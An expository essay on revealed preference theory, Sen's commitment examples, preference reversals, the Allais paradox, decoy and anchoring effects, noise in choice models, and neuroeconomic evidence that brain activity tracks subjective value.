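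Samuelson's theory avoided this difficulty by assuming that shoppers know exactly what they are buying. Without that assumption, a behaviourist can describe the options as the person saw them. On that description, Romeo chose between death and life without Juliet, and Sam chose avocado. Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts this "limited mentalism" about options but argues that preferences can still be patterns of choice.

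The observer then has to find out what the person believes. Guala points out that an observer can infer preferences from behaviour only by already knowing the person's beliefs, and vice versa. Noahpinion gives a version of this problem from finance. In a standard model, a share's price depends on the payoff investors expect and on how much they value money at the time it arrives. In a simplified example, a price of $90 could come from an expected payoff of $100 and a weight of 0.9 on that money, or from $120 and 0.75. The price alone can't show which is right, but a survey of investors' expectations might.

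Limited mentalism therefore answers the objection that Romeo's case raises to the claim that preferences are patterns of choice. It does not save the rule that economists should use only choices as evidence, because somebody has to ask Romeo what he thinks or work it out from what he has seen. Economists may never have followed that rule. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that standard economics already makes meaningful use of other evidence, because it has content that no general choice procedure can reveal.

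### Choosing from commitment

People sometimes do what they think is right although they would rather do something else. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) calls this commitment and distinguishes it from sympathy. If the thought of other people being tortured makes you miserable and you help to stop it, you act from sympathy, partly for your own sake. If it makes you no worse off but you help to stop it because you think it is wrong, you act from commitment.

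Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy complains that this is unfair and says he would have taken the small one. The second asks why he is complaining, since he got the small one.

The friend reasons like a strict behaviourist. If the first boy would have chosen the small apple, he prefers it and has nothing to complain about. But the boy would have taken it out of politeness, while hoping for the large one. *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* reports Sen's view that commitment casts doubt on representing economic behaviour as maximizing a person's utility.

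That conclusion is too strong if utility only represents choices. We can describe the options more fully, as "taking the small apple and leaving the large one" and "taking the large apple and leaving the small one". The polite boy always chooses the first, so a function that gives it the higher number fits his choices. Hausman, who treats preferences as states of mind, reaches a similar result. On his account, a preference is a comparison of options that takes everything relevant into account, including duty, so nobody with accurate beliefs chooses against their preferences.

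The fuller description cannot show whether the boy wanted the small apple or took it out of politeness. He makes the same choice either way, but he has a reason to complain only if he was being polite. Sen's objection therefore still applies to limited mentalism, which adds the boy's beliefs about the apples but not his reasons for choosing between them. This matters most when economists treat choices as a guide to what is good for people.

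### The last apple

In 1993 Sen gave another example, in which good manners make a dinner guest's choices look contradictory. The guest may take an apple from the basket or go without.

| In the basket | What the guest does |
|---|---|
| One apple | Goes without |
| Two apples | Takes one |

A guest who wants to avoid taking the last apple takes nothing when the basket holds one apple, but takes an apple when it holds two. Judged by these choices alone, the guest prefers nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second. No utility function over just "an apple" and "nothing" fits both choices.

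The menu can also give the chooser information. Sen imagines someone who would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea rather than go home, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The tea is the same, but the offer of cocaine changes what the guest believes about the host.

Limited mentalism answers the objection in both cases because it describes options as people see them. The dinner guest sees taking the last apple and taking one of two as different options, so the guest can consistently prefer taking nothing to taking the last apple, and taking one of two to taking nothing. The visitor likewise distinguishes tea with an ordinary acquaintance from tea with one who keeps cocaine in the house. The objection still defeats a theory that describes options only by their physical contents.

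### When any behaviour maximizes something

This repair is almost too easy. The shopper in the last section violated GARP by buying more of whichever fruit was more expensive. If we count "apples on the first trip" and "apples on the second trip" as different goods, the two purchases share no goods and the violation disappears. In the extreme case, we can give a utility of 1 to whatever a person does and 0 to everything else, so that everyone maximizes utility, including people who act at random.

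Such a function is useless for prediction, because we must know what the person will do before we can tell which act gets the 1. We could find out in advance by simulating the person, but then the prediction would come from the simulation, and the utility would only label the predicted act.

How much a theory rules out depends on how finely it describes the options. Suppose a guest is offered ten baskets over a year, some with one apple and some with more, and each time either takes an apple or takes nothing. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible records of these choices. The table shows how many fit a utility function, assuming the guest is never indifferent between options.

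| What counts as a different option | Records that fit |
|---|---|
| An apple from each separate basket | 1,024 |
| The last apple, or one of several | 4 |
| Only an apple | 2 |

The middle description allows for manners and still rules out 1,020 of the 1,024 records. It also predicts, for example, that a guest who left the last apple in March will leave it in June.

Philosophers have proposed several rules for deciding which differences count. John Broome would treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This excludes arbitrary distinctions, but it requires a judgement about what is rational, which behaviourists hoped to avoid. In Thoma's proposal, as Beck sets it out, the description of the options must fit what the person believes about them, provided those beliefs are consistent. It must also include any feature that the person notices and that would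 change their choice in some situation. The description would then include whether an apple is the last one, but probably not the colour of the basket.

Beck objects that this brings motives back under another name. Whether an apple is the last one affects the guest's choice because the guest cares about not taking the last one, so an observer who looks for the features that affect choice is looking for what the person's preferences track. Other philosophers already propose to describe options by what preferences track, and Beck thinks the two approaches differ only in wording.

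This objection is weaker than it looks. An observer can add a second apple to the basket and see whether the guest now takes one, without knowing whether the guest cares about manners or fears gossip. Similarly, people can discover that a switch controls a lamp without knowing the wiring. If the two approaches use the same information, that may only be because the preference-based approach was fairly behavioural to begin with.

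Another weakness of Thoma's conditions is that they may allow too many features. If "which other car is on offer" counts as a feature, even a car buyer with circular preferences becomes consistent. To keep the theory testable, economists also need to choose a short list of features in advance and use the same list for new choices. The purchase tests in the last section do this by assuming that an apple is the same good on every trip.

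### A model that can mislead

A utility function may also be a bad model of a person even when we can build one. Sotala (2010), in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, accepts that an extremely complicated function could in principle capture someone's preferences. But countless other models could too, so Sotala asks which is most useful and least likely to mislead. Utility functions suit machines designed to have stable preferences. Applied to people, they encourage us to think of values as fixed, and they leave out where those values come from and what happens while a person hesitates.

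Sotala's alternative is decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. In this theory, a person's attention moves between the possible consequences of each option, and each moment of attention adds support for one option or the other. The person acts when one option has enough more support than the other.

Suppose option A gains 200 in one event and loses 200 in another, while B loses 500 in the first and gains 500 in the second. Someone thinking about the first event would favour A by 700, and someone thinking about the second would favour B by 700. If the second event has a 60% chance, the expected utilities are −40 for A and 100 for B, so an expected utility maximizer always takes B.

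Now suppose that a person thinks about one event at a time, and that each thought has a 60% chance of being about the second event. Someone in a hurry, who acts on the first thought, chooses B 60% of the time. Someone who waits until one option is three thoughts ahead chooses B about 77% of the time. Their values are the same, and only their patience differs. (The full theory also allows for a head start from past experience and for recent thoughts to count more or less than earlier ones.)

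An economist who saw only the choices might conclude that the hurried person's preferences were less stable, or that the two people wanted different things. This is a good reason not to read a utility function as a description of how someone decides. It is a weaker argument against the idea that people have values in their heads, because decision field theory needs the payoffs 200 and 500 as inputs. Sotala notes that the 1993 version keeps these payoffs fixed, whereas real people's values change.

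In the comments on the post, a reader objected that simple utility models predict quite well how people respond to prices, and doubted that the more complicated theory would do better outside the laboratory. Sotala conceded that treating people as having utility functions can be useful, as long as we remember that this is a simplification. That seems right for studying the demand for bread, but the simplification leaves out what we need to explain why a person hesitated or changed their mind.

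### States, dispositions and causes

Mentalists want to explain what produces people's choices. Dietrich and List compare preferences to electrons, which physicists cannot see directly but have good reason to believe in. Even if choices were the only evidence, they argue, economic theories could still be about something other than choices, just as archaeologists dig up pots and pans but theorize about how people lived. The range of evidence can also grow, as it did when biologists got better microscopes. These comparisons show that economists can legitimately believe in mental preferences, but not yet that people have them.

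One reason for doubt is that the preferences in economic models are much more detailed than ordinary desires. Beck discusses Thoma's example of a woman who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To be consistent, her ranking has to compare options as specific as coffee on a quiet day and tea before a meeting. Thoma doubts that people form such rankings before they choose. On the quiet day, the woman may think only that she likes coffee.

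Beck replies that a preference need not be a conscious thought. According to functionalism, a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour, so the woman's preference can be the whole mechanism that leads her to choose coffee on some days and tea on others. If we saw her only on quiet days, we might assign her a function that always ranks coffee higher. This function would fit everything we had seen, but it would be wrong about the mechanism, which would lead her to choose tea before a meeting.

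A behaviourist can answer that the function is also wrong about the pattern, if the pattern includes choices the chooser would make but nobody has observed. This is reasonable, but it changes the view. The preference becomes a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that never breaks, rather than a summary of recorded choices.

Guala thinks that preferences are dispositions of this kind. They depend on beliefs, and different mechanisms can produce them. A person may have circular preferences because they compare cars on a different feature each time. A committee may have them because it votes by majority, even if every member's own ranking is consistent. Economists apply the same theory to both, so Guala denies that preferences are essentially mental. He compares preference to fitness in biology, which very different traits can produce.

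Guala also thinks functionalism misses what economists are arguing about. Functionalists hoped to understand the mind without studying the brain in detail, whereas behavioural economists want their colleagues to look at the mechanisms behind choice. Guala's disagreement with Dietrich and List is partly about words, since all three distinguish preferences from the processes that produce them.

The remaining objection to behaviourism is that it makes causal explanations of choice circular. If preferring the vegetarian dish is just choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" means that she chose it because she chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, responds that an explanation need not name a cause. On the unificationist account, we explain something by showing that it belongs to a pattern that covers many other cases. A utility function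 that fits a hundred purchases would explain the next one in this sense.

This answers the charge of circularity, since the pattern is more than the single choice. But economists also want to know what would happen if preferences changed, and for this they need to know what causes choices. Beck considers whether one choice could cause another. By the independence axiom, someone who prefers coffee to tea should also prefer a coin toss for coffee to a coin toss for tea. If somebody jogged that person's arm so that their hand landed on the tea, we would still expect them to pick the coin toss for coffee. To change both choices, we would have to change whatever produces them.

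A behaviourist could say instead that circumstances cause choices, and that a preference describes how a person responds to those circumstances. Beck tests this with an example from Guala. Tony gives nothing towards the neighbourhood Christmas fair because he expects nobody else to give, and he is sorry that it won't take place. Vince gives nothing because he hates Christmas fairs. A behaviourist can describe the difference by saying that Tony would give if he expected others to. But we can guess this from Tony's regret, and behaviourism offers no simple reason why a feeling should be evidence about a choice he has never made. The guess makes sense if one state of mind produces both the regret and the choice. Limited mentalism faces the same objection, because it allows for Tony's beliefs about his neighbours but not for his desires.

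## Preferences that depend on how the question is asked

If preferences are states of mind, the brain might store a utility for each option and consult it when making each decision. Experimenters can test this by asking about the same options in different ways. If the canteen customer's stored utility is higher for soup than for the sandwich, the customer should choose the soup and also be willing to pay more for it, because both answers depend on the same two utilities.

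The argument also works for gambles. A gamble's cash value is the sum of money that a person finds as good as the gamble. Since more money has more utility, a gamble with a higher utility also has a higher cash value. People should therefore rank gambles the same way whether they choose between them or put a price on each. Economists call this requirement procedural invariance.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

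In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people to choose between two bets and later to put a price on each bet separately. In each pair, the P-bet offered a high probability of a modest prize, and the $-bet a lower probability of a bigger one. Many people chose the P-bet but put a higher price on the $-bet. In the first of three experiments, 73% of the participants priced the $-bet higher every time they had chosen the P-bet. Few people chose the $-bet and put a higher price on the P-bet.

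The economists David Grether and Charles Plott doubted that this would matter for economics. They wrote in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) that they had designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". In one of their pairs of bets, the P-bet paid $4 with a probability of 35/36 and otherwise lost $1. The $-bet paid $16 with a probability of 11/36 and otherwise lost $1.50. Both bets are worth about $3.85 on average.

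Some participants got a fixed payment, and others played for real money. When participants chose a P-bet, they put a higher price on the $-bet 56% of the time with a fixed payment and 70% of the time with real money. When they chose a $-bet, they put a higher price on the P-bet only 11% and 13% of the time, respectively. Careless answers to hypothetical questions therefore don't explain the reversals.

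A later experiment showed more precisely where the conflict arises. In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) had 184 people choose between a P-bet and a $-bet eight times. The participants also chose repeatedly between each bet and various sure sums, which gave an estimate of the bet's cash value based only on choices. Finally, they used a slider to state each bet's cash value four times. A payment rule gave them a reason to answer honestly.

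| | P-bet: 80% chance of £12 | $-bet: 25% chance of £50 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | £9.60 | £12.50 |
| Average cash value inferred from choices | £8.18 | £6.55 |
| Average cash value people stated | £8.87 | £18.32 |

People chose the P-bet 80% of the time, which agrees with the values Loomes and Pogrebna inferred from people's other choices. Only 13 people's choices conflicted with those inferred values, 12 of them in the usual direction. When Loomes and Pogrebna used people's stated values instead, 117 people reversed in the usual direction and one in the other. People's choices were mostly consistent with each other but conflicted with the prices they stated, which rules out circular preferences as the main cause of the reversals.

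Lichtenstein and Slovic had suggested that this happens because people who have to name a price start from the prize and adjust downwards for the chance of not winning it, but don't adjust enough, so the error grows with the prize. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The slider experiment fits this account fairly well, since the stated value of the $-bet was almost three times the value inferred from choices, while that of the P-bet was only about 8% higher.

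### The Allais choices

Maurice Allais's gambles test expected utility itself. Imagine a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, one of which the organizers draw at random.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Mixed gamble | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 11% gamble | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
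| 10% gamble | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose the sure million over the mixed gamble, but the 10% gamble over the 11% gamble. If we set the utility of nothing at 0, expected utility gives:

- Sure million over mixed gamble: u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.89 × u($1m), and therefore 0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m).
- 10% gamble over 11% gamble: 0.10 × u($5m) > 0.11 × u($1m).

No utilities satisfy both conditions. The table also shows why the choices violate the independence axiom. Tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever gamble a person picks from a pair, so they should not affect the choice. On the other 11 tickets, the two pairs are identical.

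*On rereading Savage* (2021) lists Paul Samuelson, Milton Friedman and Kenneth Arrow among the people who violated the axiom when Allais presented the problem at a meeting in 1952. The statistician Leonard Savage, who had helped to develop expected utility theory, also violated it at first. After setting the gambles out as numbered tickets, he decided that one of his choices had been a mistake. This supports the axiom as a rule for careful reasoning, but it also suggests that expected utility poorly describes what people do before they reason carefully.

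The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a simpler version in 1979. In their first question, 80% of people chose a certain 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000. In the second, 65% chose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. The second question is the same as the first, but with both probabilities divided by four. If u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000), then 0.25 × u(3,000) must be greater than 0.2 × u(4,000), so the majority should have stayed with 3,000. Economists call this pattern the common-ratio effect.

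The usual explanation is Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people give small probabilities too much weight and treat certainty as special. Another explanation is that missing a sure 3,000 hurts more than missing a 25% chance of it. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) includes what another choice would have brought in the description of each outcome, and the choices then satisfy independence. Treating the last apple as a different option from one of several apples uses the same method.

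Unlike preference reversals, the Allais choices are compatible with a stored value for every gamble. Someone who valued gambles using prospect theory would make these choices and could also price the gambles in the same order. The choices refute only the claim that a gamble's value is its expected utility. The departure from expected utility may also be small. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) calculates that, in one version of the problem, adjusting the probabilities in the independence axiom by 0.02 is enough to reconcile the axiom with prospect theory.

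The effect is also less general than its fame suggests. A review of earlier experiments, *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, counts how many designs produced each result:

| | Designs | Expected effect | No effect | Opposite effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allais paradox | 81 | 46.9% | 33.3% | 19.8% |
| Common-ratio effect | 143 | 59.4% | 30.1% | 10.5% |

Experimenters can make either effect appear, disappear or reverse by changing details such as the size of the prizes.

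### Adding an option that almost nobody wants

Suppose a shop sells a cheap beer rated 50 for quality and a more expensive one rated 70. It then adds a third, also rated 70, that costs even more. Almost nobody should buy the new beer, and if the brain stored a utility for each beer, adding it should not change anyone's preference between the other two. In 1982 the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found that such a decoy made people more likely to choose the option that was clearly better than it, which here is the cheaper of the two beers rated 70.

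The decoy effect has not held up well outside this kind of task. In 2014 Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported 91 attempts to produce it, of which only 11 gave a statistically reliable effect. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found in the same year that it was common when people compared options described by numbers, but mostly vanished when they saw pictures or tried the products. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy works only if people notice that it is worse than one of the other options and don't already have a firm preference. The effect therefore seems real but narrow. (Some neuroscientists explain it by the way neurons adjust their activity to the options on offer.)

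### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

In 2003 the behavioural economists Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked business students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product. Although the digits have no bearing on a keyboard's value, students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

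Whatever their digits, nearly all the students still offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for an ordinary one. In another experiment, participants named the payment they would accept for listening to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for more than those who had considered 10 cents, but both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec called this combination of arbitrary price levels and orderly differences "coherent arbitrariness".

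Later experiments usually found smaller effects. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis used the same method and found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the prices of lotteries. Across 53 studies, the average effect was moderate, and it was larger for buying prices than for selling prices. An arbitrary number can therefore affect a price, but the threefold difference for the keyboard is not typical.

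### Preferences that people construct

Slovic and others concluded from such results that people often construct a preference while answering, rather than report one they already have, and that the question affects which information they use. In a 1990 review of preference reversals, Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler compared this view to that of a baseball umpire who holds that pitches are neither balls nor strikes until the umpire calls them.

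The theory predicts nothing unless it explains how people construct their preferences. One explanation is that they start from the prize and adjust too little. Another is query theory, which Composto, Duncan and colleagues, in *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, present as an explanation based on attention and memory. According to query theory, people ask themselves a series of questions, and the reasons they think of first make it harder to recall reasons on the other side. Someone selling a mug thinks first of reasons to keep it, while a buyer thinks first of what else the money could buy. The wording of a question can change the order in which people think of these reasons.

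Wording can change people's choices even when the options are the same. In a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, most participants prefer a programme that saves 200 for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the certain programme is described as one in which 400 people will die, most prefer the gamble. Critics replied that the descriptions are incomplete, because "200 will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) tested this objection and found that the effect remains with full descriptions.

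People could still be building their answers from something stable. In the slider experiment, they clearly preferred more money to less and better odds to worse, and their answers were orderly within each kind of task. A brain could store these simpler attitudes and combine them differently when choosing and when setting a price. The experiments are strong evidence against a finished ranking that the brain consults for every question, but weaker evidence against stored values of any kind.

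### What noise can explain

People sometimes answer the same question differently on different occasions. In 1951 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered people a gamble with a one-third chance of losing 5 cents and a two-thirds chance of winning a prize, and they varied the size of the prize. One participant always refused when the prize was 7 cents or less and always accepted at 16 cents, but gave mixed answers in between. Random utility models describe this by adding a random amount to a stable utility each time a person decides.

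Such noise can look like a systematic inconsistency. Loomes and Pogrebna describe 100 imaginary people who are equally likely to choose a P-bet or a $-bet, and who value both at the same sure sum. Their choices involving the $-bet are noisier. When offered a higher sure sum, they still choose the $-bet over the money 27% of the time, but the P-bet only 7% of the time. About 12 or 13 people will then choose the P-bet over the $-bet, the $-bet over the money and the money over the P-bet. Only two or three will show the opposite cycle. A standard statistical test would therefore suggest that this population has circular preferences, although nobody in it does.

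*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar argument to the gap between people's choices and the prices they state. Suppose someone values a lottery at $10 and we offer them $11 instead. If their choices are very noisy, they might take the $11 only 60% of the time. If their pricing is more accurate, they might price the lottery below $11 in 90% of cases. The percentages differ although the preference is the same. If errors are equally likely in either direction, a stable preference requires only that both percentages fall on the same side of 50%.

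In 72% of 323 earlier experiments, more people favoured the safer option when choosing than when pricing. But O'Donoghue and colleagues could reject stable preferences in only 20% of the experiments, even on their strictest assumptions about noise. This test cannot detect much, because it compares only group percentages. Using other data that linked each person's choices to the same person's prices, and assuming that tastes and errors follow bell curves, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 sets of experiments. Some of these rejections may reflect a failure of the bell-curve assumption. The direction also varied:

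| Comparison | More cautious answers |
|---|---|
| Sure sum or lottery with two outcomes | When choosing |
| Sure sum or lottery with three outcomes | When pricing |
| Two lotteries with two outcomes each | Neither |

The old rule that people are more cautious when choosing than when pricing is too simple, but the two methods still seem to give different results.

Noise cannot plausibly explain the most extreme reversals in the slider experiment. Of the 184 participants, 85 typically valued the $-bet at more than £12 but chose the P-bet all eight times, although it could never pay more than £12. Even someone who chose by tossing a coin would have only a 1 in 256 chance of choosing the P-bet every time. Almost all the participants (94%) stated a higher value for the $-bet than their choices implied. This may be because people are unsure of their values and have more room to overstate the price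 of a bet that might pay £50, but an error that goes the same way in almost everyone is still a bias in how people set prices.

The common-ratio effect is harder to judge. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. If the noise stays the same size and follows a bell curve, someone who chooses the sure 3,000 in 80% of trials will choose the 25% chance of 3,000 in only about 58%. An experimenter who looks only for a drop would wrongly conclude that this person violates expected utility. But noise of this kind cannot push the figure below 50%, and in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment it was 35%.

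In *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) therefore count an experiment as showing the effect only if the majority switches. The majority did so in 41% of the 143 earlier designs and switched the opposite way in 7%. In experiments that Christina McGranaghan and colleagues published in 2024, the majority switched each way in 10% of designs. McGranaghan's group used a wider range of prizes and probabilities, whereas earlier researchers mostly chose gambles with similar average payouts. Echenique and Tserenjigmid tried 3,645 combinations on a simulated person who follows prospect theory, and only 383 produced the switch, so an experimenter who picks gambles arbitrarily will usually miss it.

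A mixture of people with different tastes and different amounts of noise could still produce a switch without anyone violating expected utility. Suppose 70% of people prefer 3,000 in both pairs. They always take it when it is certain, but pick each of the two small chances half the time. The other 30% prefer 4,000 but mistakenly take the sure sum a third of the time. Then 80% would choose 3,000 when it is certain and 35% when it is not, exactly as in 1979. Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that a test allowing for every such mixture has almost no power. In 10,000 simulations of people who follow prospect theory, it rejected expected utility three times, while the majority test did so 9,727 times. This is a good reason to prefer the majority test, but it doesn't rule out the mixture.

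Random utility models cannot explain why adding a decoy increases another option's share. If an option has the highest utility of the three, it still has the highest utility when the decoy is removed, so adding a decoy can only reduce the other options' shares or leave them unchanged. Random errors also cannot explain why the prices people offer for a keyboard follow the digits of their social security numbers, since the errors would be unrelated to the digits. But people who are unsure what a keyboard is worth to them may be easier to influence.

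### Whether experience uncovers a preference

Plott later offered a different defence of stable preferences, the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people give impulsive answers to unfamiliar questions, but practice, feedback and real consequences help them find out what they want. The hypothesis therefore attributes the early anomalies to inexperience rather than a lack of preferences.

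In *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), James Cox and David Grether had people price bets in an auction with immediate feedback. The usual preference reversals appeared in the first round. After five rounds, people's bids mostly agreed with their choices, and the remaining reversals were no longer mainly in one direction.

But people in repeated auctions may learn the market price instead of their own preferences. If sellers who ask too much for a $-bet see it trade for less, they may lower their price to match. Their prices and choices would then agree more often, even if they had learned nothing about how much they wanted the bet. To separate the two explanations, experimenters need to check whether people who see different market prices end up with different values for the same bet.

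The noise experiment suggests another reason why consistency is weak evidence for a prior preference. Suppose two people start from different arbitrary numbers, and as a result one person's first price for listening to the noise is twice the other's. If each then sets every other price in proportion to the length of the noise, both people's later answers will fit a utility function perfectly and therefore pass GARP.

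## Brain activity that tracks value

Orderly prices can grow out of an arbitrary first answer, and noisy choices can hide a stable preference, so behaviour alone cannot show whether the brain computes values. For the mechanistic reading to hold, neuroscientists would have to find brain activity that meets four conditions:

- It follows subjective value, which is what an option is worth to this person or animal, and not just a physical property such as size or sweetness.
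- It covers unlike goods, so that equally good options produce equal activity whatever they consist of.
- It comes before the choice.
- Altering it changes the choice.

Brain activity can track value without contributing to a choice, just as a speedometer tracks a car's speed without driving the wheels. An effect on choice doesn't show that the activity represents value either, since a blindfold also changes what people choose. The evidence has to cover all four conditions, and so far it comes from different species, tasks and parts of the brain.

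### An exchange rate between juices

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. A monkey cannot report how much it likes a juice, but its choices show how much of one juice it will give up for another.

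Suppose a monkey takes one drop of grape juice over two drops of water, takes four drops of water over one of grape juice, and chooses each equally often when the offer is one drop against three. A drop of grape juice is then worth three drops of water. If we also assume that two drops are worth twice as much as one, we can express every offer in drops of water:

| Offer | Value of the grape juice | Value of the water | Choice | Value of the chosen drink |
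|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 2 water | 3 | 2 | Grape | 3 |
| 1 grape or 6 water | 3 | 6 | Water | 6 |
| 2 grape or 2 water | 6 | 2 | Grape | 6 |
| 2 grape or 10 water | 6 | 10 | Water | 10 |

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three types of neuron:

- Offer-value neurons follow the value of one particular juice on offer, whether or not the monkey chooses it.
- Chosen-value neurons follow the value of whichever juice the monkey chooses.
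- Choice neurons show which juice the monkey chooses, regardless of its amount.

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, report that these three quantities explained the recordings better than many alternatives, including the total value on offer and the difference between the two values. The activity was related to the juices rather than the movements, since it did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, or on which way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it.

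A chosen-value neuron gives better evidence of subjective value than an offer-value neuron. In the table, a chosen-value neuron responds equally to six drops of water and two drops of grape juice, although they differ in taste and volume. A neuron that responded only to the number of drops would look just like an offer-value neuron, because the value of the grape juice rises in step with its amount.

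One way to separate value from amount is to let a monkey drink its fill. Wolfram Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons* describes an experiment in which monkeys received blackcurrant and grape juice together and gradually gave up less blackcurrant juice for the same amount of grape juice. The grape juice had lost value to them. The neurons' responses changed to match the new exchange rate, which would not have happened if they had tracked only amounts.

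In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* (2007), Padoa-Schioppa and Assad examined whether a juice's value signal depends on the alternative. It did not: a neuron that followed the value of apple juice did so in the same way whether the other drink was grape juice or water. Choices that follow such values must be transitive. If a monkey chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, at least one juice would need a different value depending on what it was up against. (The neurons do adjust to the range of values on offer, so a given firing rate does not stand for a fixed value.)

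### Pictures, snacks and milkshakes

A common currency would have to cover goods much less alike than two juices. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe an experiment by Karli Watson and Michael Platt in which male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex tracked the value implied by this trade. Other experiments found orbitofrontal activity that combined the amount of juice with the delay before it arrived, or with the effort the monkey had to make.

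In people, most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany the activity of large groups of neurons. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, combined 206 fMRI studies with 3,857 participants in total. The outcomes included money, drinks, pictures and social feedback. For each point in the brain, they calculated how many studies reported an effect within 10 millimetres, counting increases in activity with value separately from decreases.

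In some areas, including the anterior insula and the thalamus, both increases and decreases were common. These areas may respond to anything important, good or bad. Suppose an area is very active for large wins and large losses but quiet for small ones. Its activity will rise with value in a study that uses only wins and fall with value in one that uses only losses.

Activity more often rose than fell with value in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the middle of the frontal lobe, and in the ventral striatum, deeper in the brain. This was true for money and for basic rewards such as juice, both when people faced a decision and when they received the outcome. Bartra and colleagues call the two regions a "valuation system".

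Activity in the ventral striatum is less specific to value than activity in the vmPFC. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* reports brain activity in 18 people as they waited for rewards and punishments. Activity in the ventral striatum followed both the value of the outcome and its importance, while activity in the vmPFC followed value but had no detectable relation to importance. With so few participants, the study could have missed a weak one.

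Combining so many different tasks could also distort the results. *Economic value in the Brain* (Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) therefore included only studies in which people bid for goods in an auction that gave them a reason to bid what the goods were worth to them. In a conference summary of the paper, which covers 24 such studies with 731 participants, activity in the ventral striatum again rose with the amount people would pay.

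These analyses show where effects cluster but not how large they are, so they cannot establish whether $5 and a snack worth $5 to the same person produce equal activity. A sphere with a radius of 10 millimetres contains millions of neurons, so money and food could affect different neurons in the same area.

Experiments that offer the same people several kinds of goods come closer to testing whether the brain uses a common currency for value. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes one by Vikram Chib and colleagues, in which activity in a single part of the vmPFC tracked the value people placed on money, trinkets and snacks. In *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation*, activity in the vmPFC, ventral striatum and part of the parietal cortex tracked people's rankings across four categories of goods.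 The relation held when the researchers left out any one category, so no single category was responsible for it.

*Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options* (Seak, Volkmann and colleagues, 2021) tested directly whether equally good options produce equal brain activity. The 24 participants chose between combinations of a fatty milkshake and a sugary one. Someone might find 5 ml of the sugary milkshake exactly as good as 3 ml of it with 2 ml of the fatty one. An indifference curve is a line on a graph through all the combinations that a person finds equally good. After 504 choices, Seak and colleagues had three such curves for each participant, with five combinations on each.

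The participants then saw one combination at a time in the scanner. If activity follows utility, it should rise from a lower curve to a higher one but stay the same along each curve. Activity in the striatum, the midbrain and the orbitofrontal cortex roughly fitted this pattern. In the striatum and orbitofrontal cortex, it was also higher for a better combination even when that combination contained less of one milkshake, so it did not simply follow the amount of fat or sugar. The participants' bids for the milkshakes also rose from lower curves to higher ones, with no trend along each curve.

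The evidence that activity rises from one indifference curve to the next is better than the evidence that it stays level along each curve. Seak and colleagues excluded any spot where activity clearly changed along a curve, so the level pattern is partly a result of how they chose the spots, and 24 people are too few to rule out small changes. Several other areas, mostly in the cortex, did respond differently to equally good combinations. The experiment shows that parts of the human brain behave much like a utility scale for two milkshakes, but it doesn't show that the brain has a single scale for everything.

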